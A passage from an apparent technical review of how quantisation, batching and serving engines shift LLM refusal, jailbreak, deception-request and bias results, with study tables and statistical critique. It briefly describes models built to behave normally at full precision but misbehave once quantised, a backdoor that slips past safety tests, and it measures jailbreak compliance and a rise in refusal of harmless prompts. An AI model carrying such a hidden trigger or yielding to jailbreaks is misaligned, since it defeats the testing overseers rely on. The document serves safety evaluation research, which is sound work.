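| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 points | −61.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
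| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |

Every change in refusal is a whole multiple of 1/220, so each rate probably comes from 220 prompts. If so, the standard error of a change is at most 4.8 points, and even the smallest loss in the table is unlikely to be due to chance. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies from across the study and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. The relabelling did not remove any of the nine versions from the list.

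Rounding may not be the only cause of these losses. One 1-billion-parameter model's quality score rose by eight points after conversion to 4 bits. Rounding should not cause that, so something else probably changed. Kadadekar ran the llama.cpp formats through Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ files through two other libraries. As the comparison of engines showed, Ollama's default settings and prompt handling can change scores substantially. If the 16-bit originals also ran on Ollama, the AWQ and GPTQ results partly reflect a change of software.

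The llama.cpp results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. When scored by the same judge, refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 points for any model in Q4_K_M, the popular 4-bit format, but by up to 57 points with AWQ and 51 with GPTQ.

Kadadekar also calculated 36 correlations between quality and safety measures within each model, and every one was positive in some models and negative in others. This result is weaker than it sounds, because if each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, its sign would be the same in all six models only one time in 32, and about 35 of the 36 would have mixed signs by chance. The individual versions in the table are better evidence that quality measures cannot replace a refusal test.

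Examining the models' internals did not provide a quicker safety test either. In the AWQ and GPTQ versions, the internal direction associated with refusal stayed almost the same as in the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 even where refusal collapsed. Changes in the wording of refusals were more informative. Scoring replies by their openings and length flagged all nine versions, plus one borderline case. But Kadadekar set the score's weights and thresholds on the same data, and anyone using it must still send the model harmful requests and collect the replies.

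### Deception, refusal and following instructions

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) argue that quantisation affects some kinds of behaviour more than others. They ran Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts from each of four tests and used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to judge the responses. Their INT4 version used plain rounding of the weights, without AWQ's protection.

| Behaviour | BF16 | INT8 | AWQ, 4-bit | Plain INT4 |
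|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out a request to deceive (DeceptionBench) | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Fulfils a harmful request (SORRY-Bench) | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Follows precise instructions (InFoBench) | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Succeeds at an ordinary request (WildChat) | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |

With 300 prompts, the BF16 deception rate has a standard error of 2.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±5.6 points. The standard error of a difference between two versions is about 4.1 points for deception and 3.1 points for harmful requests. Only two of the 12 changes from BF16 exceed two standard errors, both in plain INT4: deception rose by 11.0 points (2.7 standard errors), and success at ordinary requests fell by 8.3 points (2.1 standard errors).

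Even if quantisation had no effect, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing a change of at least 2.7 standard errors in one or more of 12 independent comparisons. The increase in deception is therefore probably real. Most of the other differences, including those that make the pattern look uneven, are small enough to be noise. DeceptionBench tests whether a model carries out requests to deceive, so the result is not evidence that quantised models start lying to users unprompted.

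On harmful requests, the two 4-bit versions differ more clearly from each other than either does from the original. Plain INT4 fulfilled 19.0% of the requests and AWQ 11.0%, a gap of 2.8 standard errors. A tester could therefore report that 4-bit quantisation weakened or strengthened refusal in this model, depending on which version they used.

A second test in the same paper gives better evidence that plain INT4 weakens refusal. It used 426 SORRY-Bench prompts and a judge trained for that benchmark. The share of prompts fulfilled rose from 35.9% in BF16 to 44.1% in INT4, an increase of 2.5 standard errors.

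Safety tests can also mistake incoherent text for compliance. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, plain INT4 raised the measured fulfilment of harmful requests from 56.7% to 77.6%, but the share of repetitive, incoherent replies also rose, from 3% to 42%. When asked for an insult, the INT4 model kept repeating forms of the word "insinuate". Some of the apparent loss of refusal is therefore probably a loss of the ability to write coherent replies.

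### Quantised models that refuse as often or more often

Human reviewers found no meaningful safety loss in one of the 4-bit Llama models, which was quantised with QUIK. Kharinaev and colleagues paid five linguists to label the answers, and the linguists rated 90.8% of the quantised model's answers safe, compared with 90.6% for the original.

Quantisation also barely changed the refusal rate of a larger model. *QuantiBias*, a 2026 paper by Emilio Ferrara, tested versions of Qwen3.6-27B on directly harmful requests and found refusal rates of 97.9% in BF16, 97.8% at about five bits per weight and 97.7% at about one bit. The model probably favoured refusal by a wide margin on such requests, so the result may not extend to borderline requests or jailbreaks.

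Some models refuse more after quantisation. Kaya gave 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama 3.2 3B, and its 4-bit version complied with 34.8% of them, against 45.0% for the original (a change of −10.3 points, with a 95% interval from −14.0 to −6.2). The 4-bit version's refusal rate was also 5.7 points higher on 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. This second comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the model had become more likely to refuse prompts written in that style, so the drop in compliance doesn't show that it had become better at recognising harm.

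Whether quantisation makes a model more or less vulnerable can also depend on the type of attack. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Belkhiter and colleagues in which quantised models resisted attacks borrowed from other models better than the originals did, but were more vulnerable to attacks designed directly for them.

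### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Most bias tests ask a model to choose an answer from a list. *QuantiBias* adds open questions in eight languages that give the model room to volunteer a stereotype, such as how to deal with tenants who pay late when some are students and others are middle-aged. Two language models judged the answers separately. The table covers versions of Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning switched off:

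| Bits per weight | Harmful requests refused | Correct on BBQ, a multiple-choice bias test | Stereotyped answers, Qwen3-8B as judge | Stereotyped answers, Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97.9% | 97.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 5.2 | 97.8% | 97.0% | 4.2% | 23.8% |
| 2.8 | 98.4% | 97.4% | 5.3% | 26.7% |
| 1.1 | 97.7% | 96.8% | 7.8% | 26.6% |

After quantisation, refusal and multiple-choice scores hardly changed, but Claude labelled about a quarter of the open-ended answers as stereotyped. This is good evidence that a model can pass the usual checks and still produce stereotypes. Ferrara did not run the open-ended test on the 16-bit model, which might give just as many stereotyped answers, so the result is not evidence that quantisation caused the stereotypes.

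Ferrara (2026) writes in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, an opinion article about the paper, that a model can pass every test and still reach users "measurably more biased". That comparison requires the 16-bit result, which is missing. Ferrara also writes that precision labels understate compression by a factor of three to 14. In the paper, the labels mostly overstate compression, because most of the mixed-precision files hold 11% to 40% more bits than their labels suggest. The factor of three to 14 matches how much smaller the files are than the 16-bit original.

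The trend across the compressed versions depends on the judge. The stereotype rate nearly doubled between the first and last versions according to Qwen3-8B's labels, but changed by less than three points according to Claude's. Claude's labels are more credible here. On a separate set of 160 answers, they agreed with those of a third judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85% of the time, while Qwen3-8B's labels were uncorrelated with either. Ten of the 48 answers from the one-bit version that Qwen3-8B had flagged contained no stereotype.

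A test of five other model families comes closest to providing a baseline because it includes 8-bit versions. Neither judge's ratings differed significantly between 8 bits and 2 bits in any family, although Claude judged only 60 answers per version. On a second open-ended test, CEB, both judges rated the 2-bit versions as more biased than the 4-bit versions. The bias rate based on Claude's ratings rose from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% at 2 bits, with about 960 answers per version. Compression well below 4 bits may therefore increase bias, but the evidence that INT4 does so is weak.

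Al Hakim and colleagues got mixed results on StereoSet, although they conclude that quantisation consistently makes models less fair. StereoSet's combined score is higher when a model writes sensible text without favouring stereotypes. They applied five methods, including GPTQ, AWQ and the W8A8 method SmoothQuant, to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Of the 15 quantised versions, eight scored higher than the original model and seven lower, and none moved by more than 1.9 points.

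Overall bias scores may stay stable even when individual answers change. *QuantiBias* cites Rath and Maliakkal (2026), who found that after 3-bit quantisation, models gave stereotyped answers to 6% to 21% of the BBQ questions they had previously answered without bias. It also cites Hua and colleagues (2026), who found that such changes often cancel out in the average while results for individual social groups change greatly.

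### Rounding error compared with random noise

Quantisation might change refusal because any disturbance of the weights damages it, or because the particular pattern of rounding errors matters. To distinguish between these explanations, Kaya made copies of each model with errors as large as those of 4-bit rounding but arranged differently.

For a weight matrix $W$, let $E$ be the rounding error, meaning the value recovered from the 4-bit code minus the original weight. Kaya then built these 16-bit copies:

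- $W + E$ contains the real rounding error and should behave like the 4-bit model.
- $W - E$ reverses the sign of every error.
- Three shuffled copies keep the same error values but rearrange them within each group of 64 weights.
- Three Gaussian copies replace the errors with random numbers, scaled so that each row of the matrix changes by as much as it did under rounding.
- $W + \tfrac{1}{2}E$ and $W + 2E$ halve and double the real error.

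The refusal tests came in two forms. In the first, Kaya supplied the opening eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and counted how often the model continued with harmful content. In the second, the model wrote its own reply to the 400 jailbreak prompts. Qwen2.5-14B judged the results. Two models had shown a clear change, each in a different test:

| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreaks complied with |
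|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 points | −1.3 points |
| 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error in a 16-bit copy, $W + E$ | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Reversed error, $W - E$ | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of the six random copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The random copies averaged close to zero, and reversing the real error appeared to reverse its effect. Simple calculus accounts for this pattern. For a small error, the change in refusal is roughly

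$$\Delta R \approx g \cdot E$$

where $g$ records how sensitive refusal is to each weight. Reversing $E$ then reverses the change and halving $E$ halves it, while random errors mostly cancel out. Kaya's half-size error made Llama comply 5.8 points less often, a little over half of the full effect. It barely changed how well the model predicted ordinary text, so a perplexity check would probably have missed it.

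Quantisation affected safety differently across the three models in these tests. It made Qwen2.5-3B easier to push into harmful replies and made Llama 3.2 3B refuse more, while Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test. Whether a given 4-bit file becomes more or less compliant depends on how its rounding errors change the weights that affect refusal.

Kaya did not measure other behaviour, such as arithmetic, in the same copies, so the experiment does not show that refusal is more fragile. Random noise can also change how often a single model complies. One shuffled copy of Llama complied 7.3 points less often than the original, and one Gaussian copy complied 6.5 points more often. The three shuffled copies complied 4.8 points less often on average, nearly half of the real effect, so the size and local distribution of the errors may explain part of Llama's change. Neither reversed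 copy individually differed significantly from the original, but both differed clearly from the real 4-bit versions.

An attacker can also exploit the direction of the rounding error. Kaya cites Egashira and colleagues (2024), who built models that behave normally at full precision but misbehave once a user quantises them. A safety test of the 16-bit file would miss this misbehaviour, as well as any problems that ordinary quantisation causes unintentionally.

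### Repairing the damage

One approach changes what the conversion tool tries to preserve. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, note that standard methods minimise the error in a model's outputs without regard to which outputs matter for safety. Their method uses two reference models, the finished chat model and the base model from which its developer made it. It adjusts the scalings and rotations applied before W4A4 rounding to minimise

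$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quant}}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quant}})$$

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term pulls the quantised model towards the chat model, using the chat model's most likely tokens. The second term pushes it away from the base model, using the tokens on which the two reference models differ most, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of this push. The adjustment needs only 128 passages of ordinary text and no harmful prompts.

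The table compares this method with the best of three other objectives that Wee and colleagues tried. The scores are from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge:

| Model | 16-bit chat model | Best other objective | Alignment-aware | Increase in perplexity over that objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 58.0 | 60.1 | 1.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 3.8% |
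| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 0.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 57.1 | 57.8 | 5.0% |

The method gains 0.3 to 2.1 points but makes the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. It also requires access to the base model, which not every developer publishes. It adds no multiplications to the linear layers at run time, because the tool can merge the adjustments into the weights.

SafetyBench is a poor test of whether this repair preserves refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues ran it on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with the internal direction that drives refusal deliberately removed. That version scored 73.9%, the same as the original, although its share of safe written answers had fallen from 93.1% to 63.3%. A model can pick the safe option from a list and still carry out a harmful request, so a two-point gain on SafetyBench may not reflect any improvement in refusal.

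The second approach keeps the most safety-relevant weights in 16 bits. Al Hakim and colleagues measure how sensitive a task is to each weight $\theta$ by averaging the squared gradient of the model's error on that task, which they write as $I(\theta)$. A weight's safety score is

$$S_{\text{safe}}(\theta) = I_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \beta\, I_{\text{general}}(\theta)$$

Subtracting the general term, scaled by $\beta$, picks out weights that matter specifically for safety. The method calculates a fairness score in the same way, adds it to the safety score, and keeps the highest-ranked weights in FP16 while quantising the rest to INT4. The paper reports that this reduces the damage to fairness and safety without retraining.

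Protecting weights takes little extra memory if few of them need it. Keeping 1% of weights at 16 bits instead of 4 adds an average of 0.12 bits per weight, plus the space to store their positions. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because keeping some weights at 16 bits creates the mixed-precision matrices that AWQ was designed to avoid.

It is also unclear how far protecting individual weights addresses the cause of lost refusals. Kadadekar found that safety-linked neurons had 1.39 times as much quantisation error as other neurons in AWQ and GPTQ models. But the ratio was about the same whether or not a model had lost its refusals, so it does not explain which models lose them.

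A third option is to repair the model after quantising it. Wee and colleagues describe Q-resafe, a method from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) that trains the quantised model further to restore its safety behaviour. It needs additional training data and keeps some weights at higher precision, which reduces the saving from quantisation.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all 4-bit models as one group. Kaya made several 4-bit versions of the same two models, and they behaved differently. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's rise in harmful continuations (+4.8 points) but not Llama's fall in compliance (+1.0). A GPTQ version of Llama did become less compliant (−5.2), while llama.cpp's Q4_K_M changed neither model significantly. Q4_K_M's extra bits do not explain its result, because another format that also uses five bits per weight still made Qwen2.5-3B more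 harmful.

Calibration data can greatly change a 4-bit model, but few safety studies vary it. Twagirayezu and Mitra normally calibrated GPTQ on Wikipedia text. When they used medical exam questions instead, Llama 3.1 8B's score on MedQA, a four-option medical exam, fell from 53.1% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They did not repeat their refusal tests on the version calibrated with exam questions.

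Models also differ in how safe they are before quantisation, and the prompts test different behaviours. Jailbreaks and prompts that supply the start of the reply probably produce more cases where the model is about as likely to refuse as to comply than openly harmful requests. Kaya found that Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour changed only when he supplied the start of the reply, while Llama's changed only when the model generated the start itself.

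The choice of scoring method can change a safety result by more than quantisation does. For Mistral 7B in the 4-bit Q4_K_M format, Kadadekar's phrase search and language-model judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand and estimated that 4-bit rounding raised the rate of harmful continuations from Qwen2.5-3B by 19.4 points, with an interval of 6.0 to 33.4. The automated judge's labels gave an increase of 6.2 points. Many of the disputed replies began to comply just before the 128-token limit cut them off. Kaya counted these as harmful, but the judge often did not.

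The last source of disagreement is whether the models ran natively or in simulation. Kaya's comparison of the native 4-bit model with $W + E$ also tests this. The two agreed to within 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.5 for Llama, which suggests that rounding the weights caused nearly all of the change and the 4-bit kernel very little. This result applies only to W4A16, and no comparable refusal test appears to exist for W8A8 or W4A4.

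## Safety tests when only the serving software changes

Only a few studies have measured refusals, jailbreaks or bias while keeping the weights fixed and changing the software that serves them. In small 16-bit models, changing the batch size altered about one in 600 safety verdicts. Switching engines changed one model's jailbreak rate by 8.9 points, but differences in the engines' default settings may explain much of that gap.

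### Batching and refusal

As described earlier, batch size can change a reply. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether it also changes whether a model refuses. The safety prompts were harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that test for bias. Knowledge and reasoning questions served as controls, to show whether batch size affects safety answers more than others. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause the changes.

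The paper combines four studies:

| Study | What changed | Models | Scored records | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Batch size and neighbouring requests | Three, of 1 to 3 billion parameters | 31,410 | 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of control labels flipped |
| B | Batch size | 15 | 127,224 | Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as control labels |
| C | Which other requests shared the batch | Small FP16 models on vLLM | 14,250 | No overall effect detected |
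| D | Standard or batch-invariant kernels | The three from Study A | 110 | 22 flips with standard kernels, none with batch-invariant ones |

These sizes count records, not distinct prompts, and the same prompt can appear under several conditions.

Study A initially suggested that batching changes safety answers almost four times as often as other answers. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent flips and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Most of the rest were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the program had labelled differently. This correction lowers the safety flip rate to about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected 0.14% for the control questions, leaving little evidence that batching affects refusals in particular. Only one person reviewed the replies, so the corrected rate is approximate.

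Study B supports the same conclusion with more models. Flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training did not predict which models were sensitive. More flips went from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance (81).

In Study B, the best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was how often batching changed its text at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a label can flip only if the text changes. Study B also used automated pattern matching, the kind of scoring that counted reworded refusals as flips in Study A. Such errors are more common in models whose wording changes often, which would strengthen the correlation.

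Study C held the batch size at eight and varied the other requests in the batch. It could detect only effects of at least 4.7 points, and batch sharing could be confirmed from logs in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips between safe and unsafe answers, 28 went in the unsafe direction, the opposite of the trend in Study B. That imbalance would be very unlikely by chance if the flips were independent. But they came from three conditions, and if the same prompts flipped in each, there were only about ten independent cases.

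Study D is the strongest evidence about the cause. Kadadekar took 55 cases whose scores had flipped in Study A and reran them on an H100, first with vLLM's standard kernels and then with its batch-invariant ones. The text changed in 25 cases and the label in 22 with the standard kernels, but neither changed in any case with the batch-invariant kernels. Those kernels are designed to give the same output at any batch size, so the result is partly built in. Still, because the prompts, weights and chip stayed the same, it shows that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the flips in this set-up.

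The 40% flip rate with standard kernels applies only to these cases, which had already flipped once. Of these, 22 flipped again, seven of them in the opposite direction from before, and 33 did not. The prompts that flip in one test may therefore be a poor guide to which will flip in the next.

### Batching compared with quantisation

Kadadekar concludes that quantisation has a much larger effect than batching and recommends testing it first, but bases this on unnamed companion studies and gives no figures. In Kadadekar's quantisation study, described in the previous section, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points in seven AWQ and GPTQ versions. Those losses are 75 to 425 times the 0.16% flip rate from batching. A change of software may have contributed to them, as noted earlier, but it would have to account for nearly all of the losses to reverse the ranking.

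The gap is much smaller for formats that change refusals less. In the same quantisation study, llama.cpp's 8-bit format and Q4_K_M changed refusal rates by at most 2.7 points. In Study B, batching flipped up to 2.39% of safety labels in the most sensitive model. These figures aren't directly comparable, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in a refusal rate. Nobody checked the Study B flips by hand, either. Still, the figures suggest that batching could matter about as much as quantisation when a sensitive model runs in a format that barely changes its refusals.

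### Jailbreaks on different engines

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape and colleagues measured how often adversarial prompts from JailbreakBench succeeded against two of their FP16 models, running each on Transformers and the same five engines as before. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the success rate was 51.8% on vLLM, and the highest and lowest rates were 8.9 percentage points apart. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks consistently, with a success rate of 2.0% on vLLM.

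The difference between the two models fits the earlier argument about margins, since a model that complies with about half of the attacks probably has many more borderline cases than one that complies with 2%.

Unequal defaults could explain some or all of the gap. The extra start token and Ollama's repetition penalty, described earlier, both affected the DeepSeek model. Pape and colleagues corrected them and measured the effect on mathematics and science questions, but not on jailbreaks. The result therefore shows that switching engines may change the jailbreak rate, but not that different kernels are the cause.

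Chance could also produce a gap of this size. Pape and colleagues do not give the number of prompts, but JailbreakBench has a standard set of 100 harmful requests. If they used that set, 8.9 points is about nine requests. Suppose that any two engines gave different verdicts on 25 of the 100 requests, with flips equally likely in both directions. The typical difference between two engines would be

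$$\frac{\sqrt{25}}{100} = 5 \text{ points}$$

and the gap between the highest and lowest of six engines would average about nine points, even if no engine were safer than another. Pape and colleagues averaged over 12 random seeds, but this would not remove the problem, because greedy decoding gives nearly the same replies each time. The real number of differing verdicts could be lower than 25, in which case chance would be a weaker explanation.

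### Bias on different engines

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* adds two bias tests, BBQ and StereoSet. It compares five ways of running three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, all in 16 bits. The choice of software changed factual scores more than bias scores.

Prompt handling alone had a large effect on one model. The paper converts 14 measures from the factual and bias tests to a common scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.2 1B under greedy decoding, LangChain's scores differed from the reference by 0.049 on average, and Ollama's by 0.055. LangChain used the same copy of the model as the reference, so its difference came from how it prepared the prompt.

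On vLLM, the same Llama model differed from the reference by only 0.001, but Qwen2.5-1.5B differed by 0.025. The paper attributes the Qwen difference to vLLM's kernels. They may be the cause, but the greedy settings it lists do not include a repetition penalty, so different default penalties could also be responsible.

### Estimating a safety score without rescoring

*Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) proposes a way to bound how much a safety score can change when a model changes backend, the paper's term for the software and format used to serve it. An evaluator scores the original model once, then uses the probabilities of its replies to calculate a range for the score on the new backend.

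The method builds on total variation, introduced earlier. If the total variation between two backends is 9% and a model complied with 10% of harmful requests on the first, its compliance rate on the second must be between 1% and 19%. This range is wider than necessary because the bound allows the same change of nine percentage points at every starting rate.

An integral probability boundary replaces the single number with a curve, $g$. If the original compliance rate is $q$ and the new one is $p$, then

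$$1 - g(1-q) \;\le\; p \;\le\; g(q)$$

Estimating the curve takes four steps:

1. The evaluator samples replies from the original model and has a judge score them, which gives $q$.
2. The new backend processes each prompt and reply together and returns the probability it would have given to that reply.
3. The evaluator divides this probability by the original one. A ratio of 1.5 means that the reply has become 50% more likely.
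4. The evaluator sorts the replies from the highest ratio to the lowest. To find $g(q)$, they add the ratios for the top $q$ share of replies and divide by the total number of replies. A final adjustment makes $g(1)$ equal 1.

The upper limit assumes the worst case, in which the compliant replies are exactly the ones that became most likely. The lower limit assumes they are the ones that became least likely.

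Suppose that ten sampled replies have ratios of 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. If one reply in ten was compliant, its ratio can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, so the new compliance rate is between 5% and 15%. The total variation for these ratios is 9%, so the two methods give these ranges:

| Original compliance rate | Range from total variation | Range from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
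| 10% | 1% to 19% | 5% to 15% |
| 30% | 21% to 39% | 21% to 39% |

The boundary is most useful when the original rate is close to 0% or 100%, as it often is in refusal tests. The same curve applies to any other score between 0 and 1, such as a bias rate, measured on the same prompts and replies.

### The test on Llama 3.1 8B

Kulynych and Asoodeh tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran the original in BF16 on Transformers and compared it with an ordinary deployment, an FP8 version and a 4-bit AWQ version, all served by vLLM. Only the comparison with the ordinary deployment isolates the change in serving software. The test used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, 200 from StrongREJECT and 100 from JailbreakBench, with replies of up to 512 tokens sampled at temperature 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply complied.

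The ranges for the ordinary vLLM deployment were fairly narrow, and on StrongREJECT they stayed within about five points of the original compliance rate. The ranges for the two quantised versions were too wide to replace a new safety test. The 4-bit version's measured compliance on HarmBench was close to the bottom of its range, so it complied less often than the original. The paper does not report whether that difference was statistically significant.

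The ranges widen because the ratio for a reply multiplies the changes in probability at every token. Suppose that the logarithm of the ratio varies randomly by about 0.02 per token. Over 512 independent tokens, the typical variation in the total is 0.02 × √512 = 0.45. If it is 0.1 per token, the total varies by 2.26, and many replies become ten times more or less likely. With bell-shaped variation of size $s$ in the total, the upper limit is

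$$g(q) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + s\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For an original compliance rate of 5%, this gives an upper limit of 12% in the first case and 73% in the second.

A model can get a very wide range without becoming less safe, for example if it refuses as often as before but in different words. Quantisation changes the wording of many replies, and the range has to allow for a score that depends on exactly those changes. Kulynych and Asoodeh suggest treating a wide range as a reason to test the model again.

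A narrow range is useful evidence, but it is only an estimate. The paper's error limit grows with the largest possible ratio, which can be very large for a 512-token reply, so a few hundred samples may miss rare replies that have become much more likely. The method also works better with random sampling than with greedy decoding, where a single changed token gives the original reply zero probability on the new backend.

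In addition, vLLM calculated the new probabilities by reading each finished reply in one pass. In Chen's INT8 experiment, described earlier, vLLM sometimes favoured different tokens when it read a text in one pass than when it generated the text. The ratios may therefore miss part of the difference that users would see, including any effect of batching with other users' requests.

### Quantisation and kernels together

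If only the serving software changes, rounding of the weights cannot explain a difference in safety results, but the difference could come from prompt formatting or default settings as well as arithmetic. Only Study D isolates the kernels in a safety test, and it covers 55 selected cases from three small models.

The other experiments in this section were also narrow in scope, using open-weight models of eight billion parameters or fewer, mostly in 16-bit formats and with single-turn prompts. In a longer conversation, a changed reply becomes part of the next prompt, so small differences have more chances to grow. Kadadekar excludes very large models, models spread across several chips and random sampling from his conclusions.

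Rare flips are also easy to miss. At a rate of 0.16%, a test of 300 independent prompts has a 62% chance of containing no flips. A small test that finds no difference therefore cannot show that the serving software has no effect.

No published study appears to report safety results for several number formats, each run on several kernels. Agnihotri and colleagues varied the format but not the serving software in their tests of deception and refusal. Study A included a part labelled "quantisation by concurrency", run on Ollama, but the paper gives no separate results for it. Kulynych and Asoodeh ran the 16-bit model on two engines but the quantised versions on only one. Kaya's comparison of a native 4-bit model with its 16-bit copy came closest, but it tested only one alternative to the 4-bit kernel.

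It matters to test quantisation and serving software together because quantisation can make a model more sensitive to the software, as it did in the llama.cpp caching experiment. If quantisation also makes refusals more sensitive, the 0.16% flip rate measured in 16-bit models could underestimate the rate for a 4-bit model on the same server.

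## What deployed systems actually run

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the number format, engine and chip, but users of a commercial service usually cannot see any of these. Outsiders learn about deployed systems from developers' documents and incident reports, or by sending prompts to a service and comparing the replies.

### One file, two precisions

Nemotron 3 Ultra is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from NVIDIA. According to its model card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* (2026), it has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion for each token, and a 4-bit version labelled NVFP4 came out on 4 June 2026. NVFP4 is a floating-point format, but an INT4 release can mix precisions and change with the chip in the same way.

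NVIDIA describes it as a common misconception that every layer of an NVFP4 file is in NVFP4. The main parts of this model use four formats:

| Part of the model | Original | "NVFP4" release |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts (sub-networks that each process only some tokens) | BF16 | NVFP4 |
| Shared experts and the linear layers of the Mamba blocks | BF16 | FP8 |
| Attention layers, embeddings and output layer | BF16 | BF16 |
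| Key-value cache | BF16 | FP8 |
| Mamba state | FP32 | FP16 |

(Mamba blocks do some of the work of attention. They keep a running summary of the text, called the state, where attention looks back at every earlier token.)

The weights shrink from 1,121 GB to 352.3 GB, a factor of 3.2. NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per weight including its scales, so a file entirely in that format would be about 315 GB. NVIDIA puts the actual average at 5.03 bits. At that average, between 85% and 95% of the weights must be in NVFP4, with the rest in 8 or 16 bits.

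The same file runs differently on two generations of NVIDIA chips. Blackwell chips can multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers, so they run the routed experts as W4A4. The older Hopper chips cannot, so the serving software automatically switches to W4A16, with the activations in BF16.

Knowing which formats a chip supports is not enough to work out which one a deployed model uses. Hopper chips can multiply FP8, but NVIDIA found that 8-bit weights left too little memory for multi-token prediction, which speeds up generation by guessing several tokens ahead. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report, adds that W8A8 was slower than W4A16 at this model's size, even though the chip's FP8 units are faster.

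An evaluation on Hopper does not test the rounding of activations to NVFP4 that happens on Blackwell. NVFP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each multiplied by a scale that 16 neighbouring values share. If the largest of 16 activations is 12, the scale is 2 and the three largest available values are 6, 8 and 12. An activation of 9.6 then becomes 8 on Blackwell, an error of 17%, but stays at about 9.6 on Hopper. The weights are identical on both chips, so a checksum of the file would not reveal the difference.

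Testing only on Blackwell is not enough either, because a good safety result there does not guarantee one on Hopper. Blackwell tests include both sources of rounding error, but the extra error could raise or lower the model's refusal rate, as Kaya found with errors in the weights.

NVIDIA evidently treats the two modes as separate configurations, because its technical report compares each with BF16. NVIDIA reports that its chosen method for setting the scales recovered a median of 98.5% of the BF16 score, compared with 96.8% for the simplest method, but does not say which chip the figure applies to. On OmniScience, a test of factual knowledge, the original scored 24.1 and the NVFP4 version 24.6.

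Results for a smaller model give a rough idea of how much rounding the activations lowers scores. *OSFP4* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B in NVFP4 with five conversion methods. Averaged over seven benchmarks, W4A16 versions recovered 97.9% to 100.2% of the BF16 score and W4A4 versions 96.7% to 98.9%. Rounding the activations lowered recovery by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the method. Nemotron 3 Ultra is far larger and keeps many of its layers above 4 bits, so its loss may be different. These are also capability scores, which predict refusals poorly.

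### Other mixed releases

Another NVIDIA model, described in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026), comes in two versions, one with FP8 weights and activations for Hopper and one in NVFP4 for Blackwell. The Hopper version keeps the Mamba state in FP32, while the Blackwell version stores it in FP16 with stochastic rounding, which rounds each number up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. FP16 without stochastic rounding lowered accuracy. Stochastic rounding could make two runs of the same prompt differ even under greedy decoding, unless the software uses the same random numbers each time.

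Operators can change the precision further after downloading a file. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an NVFP4 version of Beam, a model for long agentic tasks, in which only the experts run as W4A4. The key-value cache is in BF16 by default, but the release also supports an FP8 cache. Its makers checked the quantised model's probabilities against the original's on 2.1 million tokens, with a BF16 cache for both. An operator who switches to the FP8 cache runs a configuration that this check did not cover.

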